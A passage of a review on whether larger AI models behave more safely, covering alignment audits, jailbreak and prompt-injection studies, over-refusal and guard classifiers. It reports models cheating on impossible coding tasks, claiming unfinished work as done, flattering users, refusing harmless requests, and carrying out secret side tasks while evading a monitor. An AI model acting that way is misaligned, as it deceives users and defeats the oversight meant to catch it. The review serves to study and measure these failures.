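However, a model that recognises tests doesn't necessarily get a top alignment score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Sonnet 5 still scored worse on alignment than Anthropic's more capable models.

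The choice of grader raises a related doubt, because Sonnet 4.5 graded both its own transcripts and Haiku 4.5's. A bias toward its own style is a poor explanation for Haiku 4.5's better score, since that bias would have favored Sonnet 4.5. Shared blind spots are a bigger concern. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later Anthropic assessment, argues that agreement among evaluators from the same model family may only reflect shared assumptions.

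Finally, a weaker model may have fewer ways to misbehave. Anthropic tested this by telling models to do a harmful side task in secret while a monitor watched. In one scenario, a model had to settle a user's debts to friends and slip an extra payment to someone not on the list. Haiku 4.5 succeeded less often than other recent Claude models when it worked without written reasoning. When it reasoned in writing, the monitor could read the plan and usually caught it.

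Limited capability may also explain the results on impossible coding tasks. Haiku 3.5 cheated on 33 per cent of them, close to Haiku 4.5's 30 per cent and far below the rates for the Opus models, perhaps because faking a solution takes some ingenuity. But limited capability is a poor explanation for the audit results as a whole. Flattering a user or agreeing to help with a scam takes little skill, and graders can probably spot clumsy deception more easily than clever deception. Haiku 3.5, the weakest of these models, did much worse in the audit.

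### The larger models regain the lead

Haiku 4.5 did not keep its lead for long. In November 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and called it the most aligned frontier model to date, a judgement that *Claude Opus 4.5* endorses. Anthropic did not count Haiku 4.5 as a frontier model, so this claim alone doesn't establish which of the two was better aligned.

In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos Preview, the first of a new and more capable class, as its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin". *Section 4a*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that Anthropic also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It misbehaved less often but could do more damage when it did. By then the audit had grown to 2,300 sessions per model and about 30 criteria, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, so its scores are not directly comparable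 with those from 2025.

In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor by most measures but fell short of recent models from the larger Opus and Mythos classes. Still, the most capable model did not always score best. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a September system card, places Mythos 5.1 slightly below Opus 5 in the audit, although Opus 5 was two months older and less capable.

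The autumn models were closer still. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) compares Sonnet 5.5 with the slightly more capable Opus 5.5 on several tests of honesty:

- In about 4,100 simulated sessions, Opus 5.5 did better on most of eight misleading behaviours, such as flattery and claiming to have finished work that it hadn't.
- On MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, Sonnet 5.5 stuck to what it believed more often than Opus 5.5, though less often than the older Sonnet 5.
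- When the answer to a programming task was already on the computer, Sonnet 5.5 was slightly less likely to use it without telling the user.
- The two were about equally likely to admit to hidden changes in their code. Sonnet 5.5 did so 96.2 per cent of the time.

A new small model followed in October 2026. The first two rows below come from the same Anthropic page, and the third comes from *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026).

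| | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 84.3% | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 82.6% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Multi-stage hacking challenges completed, safeguards off | 3.3% | 46.1% | 67.6% |

Haiku 5.5 again beat both larger models in its family on one measure of behaviour, refusing harmful computer tasks, but its lead was only three or four tasks out of 112. The more capable Mythos 5.1 refused more than any of the three. The low figure for Opus 5.5 on coding may partly reflect a general willingness to help with security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it refused malicious requests least often but also helped most often with legitimate ones.

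Opus 5.5, the larger model, was clearly better than Haiku 5.5 at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5.5, 7.1 per cent against Haiku 5.5 and 83.2 per cent against Haiku 4.5. A year earlier, Haiku 4.5 had scored among the best of 25 model variants on a different test by the security company that made this one, so a good robustness result can quickly become outdated.

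Anthropic also repeated the test of secret side tasks. With the models' reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 49 per cent. Good behaviour explains only part of Haiku 5.5's low figure. Anthropic says the model often declined to try, but also that the monitor caught most of its attempts.

Haiku 4.5's result refutes the idea that a developer's larger models always behave better than its smaller ones. It gives little support to the opposite rule, because the lead was slight, may have come partly from recognising the tests, and disappeared within about six months. The evidence also comes from one company, which tested its own models and mostly used them as graders too. Training probably matters more than size, at least among models this close together, since the ranking on behaviour changed while the order of the product tiers stayed the same.

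Dangerous capability has followed the product tiers more closely, but small models keep gaining more of it. Anthropic now treats Haiku 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Haiku 5.5 therefore has the same protections against such misuse as Opus 5, while Haiku 4.5 needed only ASL-2.

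## How well models of different sizes refuse harmful requests

Unlike Anthropic, developers of open-weight models usually publish parameter counts, and they often release several sizes together. Researchers can therefore send the same harmful requests to small and large models from one developer and count how often each complies. In most of these tests the larger models refuse more often, but there are enough exceptions that parameter count is a poor predictor of how often a particular model will refuse.

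### Twelve models and 400 requests

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gave twelve models the same 400 harmful requests, 80 each on cybercrime, fraud, misinformation, harassment and subjects close to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Every model received each request twice, once in plain words and once inside a published jailbreak prompt that disguises it. An AI classifier, the "judge", decided whether each reply did what the request asked, and one person rechecked a tenth of the replies.

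The table gives the attack success rate for plain and disguised requests. A confused reply neither clearly refuses a disguised request nor clearly complies with it.

| Model | Parameters | Plain | Disguised | Log-odds shift | Confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.90 | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 16.8% | 65.2% | 2.23 | 21.6% |
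| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 1.91 | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.39 | 12.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 2.39 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.06 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% | 2.01 | 0.8% |
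| Gemini-2.5-Flash | not public | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.03 | 1.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | not public | 1.8% | 9.4% | 1.73 | 0.6% |

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama each appear in three sizes. When the requests were disguised, the attack success rate fell from 70.8 per cent for the smallest Qwen to 12.6 per cent for the largest, and from 65.6 to 17.4 per cent for Llama. The rates for plain requests also fell as the models got larger. The margin of error is at most five percentage points, so chance can't explain drops this large.

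Giving confused replies did not make the smallest models safe. The judge counted some of Qwen2.5-0.5B's confused replies as successful attacks, so the model's shares of confused replies and successful attacks add up to more than 100 per cent.

Compliance also varied with the subject of the request. Ten of the twelve models complied more often with requests about both cybercrime and fraud than with those about misinformation or weapons. Qwen2.5-0.5B complied with 88 per cent of disguised cybercrime requests and 54 per cent of weapons-related ones. Testing only weapons-related requests would therefore make most of these models look safer than they are.

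### Why equal shifts look unequal

Disguising the requests raised the attack success rate by 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model and by 11 for the largest. This comparison doesn't account for the smallest model's much higher starting rate, so it doesn't by itself show that small models are far more sensitive to disguise.

Pal compared log-odds instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

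odds = p / (1 − p)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, whatever the starting point. The effect on the percentage depends heavily on where it started:

| | Model that fails 2% of the time | Model that fails 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before | 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.020 | 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 |
| Odds after, multiplied by 7.4 | 0.15 | 3.17 |
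| New failure rate | 13% | 76% |
| Rise | 11 points | 46 points |

Across Pal's twelve models, the disguise multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 6 to 18 (a log-odds shift of 1.7 to 2.9). So small models answered disguised requests more often mainly because they were already worse at refusing plain ones.

The average shift was slightly larger for the six small models (2.3) than for the six large ones (2.0), but judging errors could account for the difference. Most of the large models failed on only about 2 per cent of plain requests, so a few safe replies wrongly marked as harmful would distort their starting rates. If the judge caught 90 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly marked 1 per cent of safe ones as harmful, the gap between the averages would shrink from 0.33 to 0.03.

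The log-odds help explain how disguise works, but the percentages matter more to anyone choosing a model. At these rates, 1,000 disguised requests would get about 708 harmful answers from the smallest Qwen and 126 from the largest. Testing with plain requests ranks the models in almost the same order but makes all of them look much safer than they are when requests are disguised.

### What else changed along with size

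Pal ran the models below 8 billion parameters on a graphics chip available free through Google's Colab service, and stored their parameters at reduced precision to save memory. The larger ones ran on hosted services, some of which may add their own filters. The settings that control how randomly a model picks its next word also differed. Pal did not run any model both ways to see how much these differences mattered.

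Some pairs in the table avoid the problem. The two smaller Qwen models both ran locally with the same settings, and the attack success rate still fell from 70.8 per cent for the smaller one to 51.2 per cent for the larger. For the two smaller Llama models, it fell from 65.6 to 53.8 per cent. These are real improvements, but the biggest drop in each family came between the largest local model and the hosted one, and some of that drop may have come from the hosting. The hosted Llama model also belongs to a different version of the series.

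Judging is another weak point, because the classifier and the human checker agreed least on the models with the highest attack success rates. As a severe test, Pal assumed the judge was wrong about every confused reply and subtracted them all from the successes. Excluding Phi-3.5-mini, the small models still had an average attack success rate of about 40 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the large ones.

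Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had less than half the attack success rate of the slightly smaller Llama and Gemma models. It also did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which has twelve times as many parameters. After the severe test, its rate was almost the same as that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Pal also examined the internal activity of two models when requests were disguised. In Phi-3.5-mini, the activity for refusing stayed clearly separate from the activity for complying, while in the smallest Qwen the two became nearly indistinguishable. Better training may explain Phi-3.5-mini's results, but it was also the only local model that always output the most likely next word, which could have helped.

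Mixtral's score is less surprising if you count only the roughly 13 billion parameters it uses for each token. By that count, both its size and its score fall between those of the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. Mixtral is also the oldest of the twelve models, so its training may explain its score better than its size does.

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether size affects robustness. Pal cites HarmBench, a widely used test that found no link between the two within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In another study, an automated attack's success rate against models distilled from DeepSeek's rose from about 33 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 55 per cent at 32 billion. The difference may come from the attacks, since Pal used fixed prompts, while an automated attack can adapt to its target. Pal also tested much smaller models than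 HarmBench did, and the models that are easy to break may mostly be these very small ones. Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, found that most of the 13 small models they tested were easily broken by known jailbreaks, and that some answered even undisguised harmful requests.

### The Gemma 3 models that got worse with size

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found the opposite pattern in Google's Gemma 3 family. They worried that models score well on public tests partly because the questions have leaked into the training data, so they had an AI model write new harmful requests, many based on documented incidents involving AI, and tested 24 models on 1,768 of them.

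The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, gave unsafe answers to 6.2 per cent of the requests. The rate was 8.6 per cent at 4 billion, 15.6 per cent at 12 billion and 14.5 per cent at 27 billion. The smallest and largest models had scored within about one point of each other on an existing set of fixed tests.

Deniz and colleagues read answers to a separate set of requests and found that the 27-billion-parameter model often gave an ethical disclaimer and then answered in full. When asked how to make a teammate accept the blame for someone else's mistake, for example, the large model gave a strong warning and then step-by-step advice with suggested wording, while the small model refused. A test that checks for warnings or apologies would mark the large model's answer as safe.

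The 27-billion-parameter model answered safely 85.5 per cent of the time according to the main results, but only 13.5 per cent according to an appendix table that uses the same judge. Both figures are below the 1-billion-parameter model's 93.8 per cent, so the finding that the smaller model was safer is more reliable than any estimate of the gap.

Other families in the same test behaved differently. The share of unsafe answers from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models hardly changed with size, at 1.4 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.1 per cent for the 122-billion-parameter one. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest share of all 24 models, at 48.3 per cent, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama did somewhat better. Developers can make a model of almost any size refuse these requests, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen refused them far more reliably than the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

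The Gemma result also depends on the kind of test. In a simulated hospital room, 17 of 72 models, including Gemma 3 1B, broke medical ethics in response to more than 80 per cent of harmful instructions.

### Separating size from release date and developer

That hospital test comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026). Each model controlled a simulated robot that looked after patients, and received 270 harmful instructions in plain words, including one to ignore an emergency alarm. A judge model checked each response against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics and recorded a violation if the response breached any of them.

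Violation rates averaged 54.4 per cent and ranged from 6.3 to 98.1 per cent. They differed greatly between developers, averaging 13.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude models and 80.7 per cent for Meta's Llama models. The median was 23.7 per cent for proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for open-weight ones.

Newer models and larger models were better at refusing harmful requests. But the effect of size may be hard to separate from other factors, since a developer's latest models may also be its largest, and a developer that trains its models badly may sell mostly small ones.

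Nakao and Takemoto used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that fits a single equation to all the results, to separate the effects of size, age and family. It estimates how violation rates differ between larger and smaller models of the same age, and between newer and older models of the same size. It also gives each family its own starting level, so if every Llama model is worse than average, the method can attribute that to the family instead of to size or age.

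They applied it to 45 open-weight models from four families. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the models are spread around their average. Size is on a logarithmic scale, so each increase of one standard deviation multiplies the parameter count by the same factor.

| Change, with the other held fixed | Change in violation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
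| One standard deviation larger | −10.5 points | −15.4 to −5.5 |
| One standard deviation newer | −13.0 points | −17.6 to −8.5 |

A clear size effect remained, nearly as large as the effect of release date, but neither was enough to make a model safe. The equation predicts a violation rate of about 69 per cent for a model of average size and age, and about 46 per cent for a model one standard deviation larger and one standard deviation newer.

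Once the equation included size and date, a model's family made almost no difference. Nakao and Takemoto call this finding suggestive because it is hard to reconcile with the huge gaps between developers and is based on only four families. The proprietary models, which did best, are missing from this part of the analysis because their sizes are secret. The method also can't detect whether developers put more safety work into their larger models. If they do, some of the apparent effect of size is an effect of training.

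Giskard's *In-depth Analysis* of results from Phare, its test of more than 50 models from different developers, also finds that larger models are generally safer. Newer models also tend to be safer, but release date accounts for only about 27 per cent of the variation in safety scores. The exception to the size trend is attacks that encode a request, where larger models do worse because they are better at decoding it.

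Weak models can also resist an attack by failing to understand it. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models, counting an attack as successful only if the answer was concrete and complete and matched the harmful request. It found that smaller models sometimes had lower attack success rates because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions. This failure protects against that attack, but the protection may disappear in a more capable model of the same size.

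Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open-weight models and concluded that size does not predict robustness. Their results can't support a conclusion that firm. Larger models tended to be harder to break, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. If size made no difference, a correlation at least this strong would still appear in about 12 per cent of samples of seven models. With so few models, the correlation would have to reach roughly 0.79 to be statistically significant by the usual threshold, so the study could easily miss a fairly strong effect. The models also ranged only from 3 to 14 billion parameters, while Pal's largest Qwen was 144 times the size of the smallest.

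How safe a model appears can depend on how its answers are judged. A simple program that looked for refusal phrases gave Llama 3.1 8B an attack success rate of 40.8 per cent and the older Llama 3 8B a rate of 16.8 per cent. When an AI model judged the same answers, the rates were 18.4 and 17.2 per cent. The program had counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals as successful attacks because they used curly apostrophes and it recognised only straight ones.

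### What targeted training adds

To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers have to test the same model before and after it.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, did this with three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They wanted the models to reason about suspicious requests before answering, because training a model simply to refuse often fails when someone rewords the request. But reasoning about every request is slow, and people often choose small models for their speed. Their method has two stages:

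1. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model works through 10,000 harmful requests, considering which safety policies apply and then refusing. The researchers throw out any harmful answers and train the small model on the rest.
2. They find disguised requests that the small model, with ordinary refusal training, still answers. They then train it to reason about 1,500 of these, while answering ordinary questions and refusing obvious harmful requests without stopping to reason.

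The table shows attack success rates on one set of 2,000 disguised requests.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | Reasoning about everything | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |

Shi and colleagues report that EASE cuts attack success by "up to 17%" compared with refusal training. That figure is in percentage points, so the proportional reduction is larger. The largest drop, on a different set of requests, was from 26.1 to 8.4 per cent, a reduction of about two-thirds. Models trained with EASE also kept nearly all their ability in mathematics and general knowledge. On simple questions, they wrote about a tenth as much text as models that reasoned about everything.

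Very capable reasoning models were worse teachers than the 14-billion-parameter model, probably because their reasoning was too difficult for the small models. A 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak and sometimes produced harmful answers.

The gains may be smaller in practice. The 2,000 test requests came from the same collection as the disguised requests used in training, though the two sets did not overlap. Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training examples and judged the results, so the models may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. Success rates for three other kinds of attack also fell, from 12–44 per cent to 0–6 per cent, which suggests that the training carried over to some extent, but these tests used only 50 requests.

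EASE shows that targeted training can make a small model much harder to jailbreak. It doesn't show that the small model is then safer than a large one, because Shi and colleagues tested no large models. Their rates also aren't comparable with Pal's 12.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, because the two studies used different requests and judges.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the same kind of training works better on larger models. Most of its experiments used classifiers, which are models that label text, for example as "spam" or "not spam". An attack succeeded if it made a model change a correct label to a wrong one. Using classifiers made it possible to compare models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, because even the smallest could do most of the tasks when not under attack.

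Before any safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. When models classified film reviews as positive or negative, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. In spam detection, though, one model was easier to fool than another despite having more than 50 times as many parameters.

The researchers then used adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attacked a model, added the attacks to its training data with the correct labels and retrained it. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. With more rounds it fell below 5 per cent at every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total, because each round used more.

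Large and small models benefited about equally from safety training. Large models that started out more robust remained so, but the gap did not widen. This does not support the idea, suggested by Meta's experience with mathematics training, that safety training might help small models most. Larger models also resisted attacks better when Howe and colleagues changed the attack slightly after training, though no model reliably resisted an attack that had changed more.

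Attackers can use more computation too. When attackers and defenders both doubled their computation, attacks succeeded more often at every model size tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage with large enough models. That would make large models lastingly more robust, but it assumes that a trend seen in fairly small classifiers will continue in much larger models.

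Training models for a specialist field did not have the same benefit. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 models trained for medicine with the general-purpose models they came from. Seven of the medical models had a lower violation rate than their originals, which is no better than chance. Targeted training seems to improve refusals only if it includes training to refuse.

### The cost of refusing too much

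A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a safety score means little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Neither Pal nor Shi and colleagues measured it. Their tests of mathematics and general knowledge don't substitute for that measurement, because those questions don't look dangerous.

Deniz and colleagues measured over-refusal using harmless questions that sound harmful. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more of these questions. The Qwen 3.5 models, which hardly ever gave unsafe answers, refused between 16 and 21 per cent of the harmless questions. Claude 3.5 gave unsafe answers less than 1 per cent of the time but refused 32 per cent of the harmless questions. Gemma 3 1B refused 3.7 per cent and the 27-billion-parameter version 0.3 per cent, so the small model's better safety score may partly reflect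 greater general caution. It still refused far fewer harmless questions than the Qwen models.

In the hospital test, Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one. On average, models refused 11.9 per cent of the harmless instructions, and over-refusal was not linked to safety overall. The rewritten instructions were plainly beneficial, which may be why most models could tell them apart from the harmful ones. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the versions with fewer violations refused more harmless instructions.

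Some small models did badly on both harmless and harmful instructions. Llama 3.2 3B refused 57 per cent of the harmless ones, more than any other model, yet its violation rate on the harmful ones, like that of every Llama model, was above 60 per cent. The researchers also added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models, which lowered their average violation rate only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. With the reminder, a 4-billion-parameter medical model from Google refused 96 per cent of harmless instructions, up from 7 per cent, but its violation rate on the harmful ones was still above 70 per cent.

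## Small classifiers that screen harmful text

A guard model judges whether a text is harmful. This job is much narrower than that of a chatbot, which has to refuse harmful requests and still do everything else its users want. Researchers can score a guard model's judgments against human labels, so guard models are a clear test of whether specialised training can make up for size.

### How a guard model works

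Llama Guard 3 1B, a typical example, checks a user's prompt, or a prompt and the chatbot's reply, against a list of 13 kinds of harm, such as violent crimes. It then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories of harm, according to Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-1B*. The software around the chatbot can then pass the text on or replace it with a refusal.

Guards learn to recognise harmful text from labelled examples. Alibaba trained its Qwen3Guard models on 1.19 million of them, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Some came in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat "make" as a warning sign. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard can label text "controversial", which operators can count as either, depending on how strict they want to be. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes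 guards that are instead given a written policy each time they classify text, so the operator can change the rules without retraining.

A guard makes a false negative when it lets harmful text through and a false positive when it flags harmless text. *UniGuard* (2026) warns that false positives can suppress legitimate discussion and be unfair to people whose language differs from the training data.

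Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides which error a guard makes. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tested general models as moderators, Llama 3.1 8B tended to flag everything, while GPT-5.4-mini missed nearly a fifth of harmful content. Many researchers report an F1 score instead:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. A guard that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision if most texts are harmless.

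### Ten guards and 1,445 prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten guards from seven organisations on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful and 510 harmless. Most of the prompts came from public collections, but Young wrote 145 new ones. The table shows eight of the ten guards.

| Guard | Accuracy | Harmless prompts cleared | Harmful prompts caught | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
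|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.3% | 91.2% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 82.8% | 91.8% | 78.0% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.0% | 88.0% | 77.1% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 94.3% | 44.9% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 55.5% | 65.7% | 49.9% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 95.9% | 32.2% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
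| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 97.3% | 21.8% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

In both families with two sizes of the same version, the smaller guard scored higher. Google's ShieldGemma scored 62.4 per cent at 2B and 54.7 per cent at 9B, while Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9 per cent at 1B and 48.4 per cent at 8B. Young suggests that small guards may memorise less of their training data and so generalise better.

These wins are less impressive than they look, because 64.7 per cent of the test prompts were harmful. A program that blocked every prompt would have scored 64.7 per cent, higher than seven of the ten guards. Llama Guard 3 1B caught more harmful prompts than the 8B version, but it failed to clear 36 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 3 per cent for the 8B. If half the prompts had been harmless, the two would have scored almost the same, about 61 and 60 per cent. Most real requests are harmless,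 so for many services the 1B version would be the worse choice.

ShieldGemma 2B is a stronger example of a small classifier outperforming a larger one, since it caught more harmful prompts than the 9B version and cleared nearly as many harmless ones. But its accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 per cent when Young changed the wording of its instructions, and that range was much wider than the gap between the two sizes. On the new prompts, the 9B version was slightly ahead.

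In other tests, larger classifiers do only slightly better than smaller ones, or no better. In Alibaba's own tests on English prompts, Qwen3Guard had an average F1 score of 88.1 at 0.6 billion parameters, 89.3 at 4 billion and 90.0 at 8 billion. ShieldGemma scored 70.4 at 9 billion parameters and 70.0 at 27 billion in the same tests. Together, the results suggest that size matters little for this job, at least within this range, and that a classifier's training data and flagging threshold matter much more.

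### The fall on new prompts

Every guard did worse on Young's new prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost the least, 6.5 percentage points, but it wasn't very accurate to begin with. Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate guard overall, lost 57.2 points.

The public prompts are mostly explicit about their purpose. One asks for a script that hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency. In the new prompts, the purpose tends to be disguised by a professional pretext. For example, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the vendor database. The ten guards overall misclassified prompts framed as corporate business 97 per cent of the time.

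Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the mix of prompts. About 93 per cent of the new prompts were harmful, compared with 62 per cent of the public ones, so a guard that is better at clearing harmless prompts than at catching harmful ones would lose accuracy even if it got no worse at either task. The change in mix accounts for roughly 24 of the 26 points that Llama Guard 3 8B lost, but only about 3 of the 57 that Qwen3Guard lost.

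Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable disagreements with the labels about what a guard should block. A real supplier might ask about the vendor database, and another of Young's examples asks what protects a company against social engineering, which many security staff would want to know. Young also wrote the prompts with a view to attacks that seemed likely to work. So 33.8 per cent is a poor estimate of how Qwen3Guard would do on new prompts in general, though the fall is far too large to be sampling error.

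Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's small loss also needs careful interpretation. In 11 per cent of cases, the model answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it, sometimes writing the harmful content it should have flagged. It let through only 12.5 per cent of harmful prompts but gave a correct verdict on just 49.9 per cent, so over a third apparently produced no usable verdict. The guard's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on how the surrounding software handles an unreadable answer.

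### Why public scores can mislead

A guard can score well on public prompts without having learned to recognise harm in general, most simply if its training data included the test prompts or close copies. Young suspects this happened but can't prove it, because developers rarely publish their training data.

A guard can also score higher when its training prompts were made in the same way as the test prompts, even if none are identical. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) report that a guard with 0.3 billion parameters came within 1.7 F1 points of the best of six guards with 7 to 27 billion. They trained it on the training half of the WildGuard dataset, and one of their five sets of test prompts was the other half. The result may well hold for prompts made in other ways, but we can't tell from that set.

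Classifiers can also rely on surface features as a shortcut. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that the product LLM Guard recognised some known jailbreaks but caught none of the plainly harmful questions in nine of 11 categories. It had apparently learned what jailbreaks look like, which doesn't help it detect a direct question about how to build a bomb.

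The writing style of test prompts can help a classifier detect them. For *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) generated some of their harmful prompts with a model from the French company Mistral, and a small Mistral model then caught a suspiciously high 97 per cent of the harmful prompts. When they had a different model paraphrase the generated prompts, the small model's score fell to 94 per cent and no other system's score changed much. The small model had probably recognised the other Mistral model's style.

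However, Qwen3Guard has learned more than the public prompts. Waibl and colleagues wrote or generated about 60 per cent of their harmful prompts themselves, and Qwen3Guard 8B caught 94.9 per cent of the whole set. Even if all its misses were among the new prompts, it caught at least nine-tenths of those. Taken together, the two studies probably mean that Qwen3Guard copes with new requests that are plainly harmful but does badly when the harm depends on who is asking and why.

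### Guards against large general models

Instead of using a guard, a developer can ask a large general model whether a text is harmful. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared a 7-billion-parameter guard with GPT-4, then a leading model. The guard's average F1 score on public sets of prompts was 86.1, and GPT-4's was 84.6. The guard did better on disguised prompts, while GPT-4 did better on plain ones and at recognising whether a chatbot had refused. GPT-4 had also written and labelled some of the guard's training data, so part of the guard's skill came from GPT-4.

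A year later, Mariaccia and colleagues found the opposite. Six general models, simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, all beat the five specialised products they tested. They concluded that detecting misuse takes general ability, which hand-built rules and special training can't replace. But most of those products were built to detect jailbreaks, so they were partly tested on a task they weren't designed for.

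Waibl and colleagues, one of whom led the earlier study, compared 33 newer systems, testing each specialised system only on its main task. The table gives results for plain requests.

| System | Type | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Guard | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Guard | 92.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% |
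| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Guard | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard | 18.3% | 0.0% |

A guard model with 0.6 billion parameters did better here than GPT-5.2, and guards were typically about five times faster than general models. But small size and specialisation are not enough to make a guard effective, since ShieldGemma 2B missed four-fifths of the harmful prompts.

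The comparison favours Qwen3Guard in some ways. The researchers used its strict setting, but on the lenient one the 8B version would have caught only 82.3 per cent. They also left out borderline prompts, where a strict guard would be most likely to raise false alarms. They gave every general model the same short instruction, although a longer one raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by ten points.

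General models did better on disguised requests. Waibl and colleagues put harmful and harmless requests into jailbreak prompts and counted a system as wrong if it flagged a harmless one. The typical jailbreak detector flagged 50 per cent of the harmless requests and the typical general model 14 per cent. Lakera Guard caught 95 per cent of attacks but flagged 82 per cent of the harmless requests. An operator who wants to block every jailbreak attempt, whatever it asks for, might accept that. Qwen3Guard wasn't in this part of the test.

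Guards also perform poorly on kinds of text they weren't trained on. *AgentDoG* (2026) found that general models were significantly better than existing guards at judging records of what AI agents had done. A guard trained on such records did about as well as larger general models, so the existing guards' training data was at least part of the problem.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) comes closer than these comparisons to isolating the effect of training. OpenAI trained its two open-weight gpt-oss models to apply written policies and tested each model before and after the training. An answer counted as right only if the model judged the text correctly under several policies at once.

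| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
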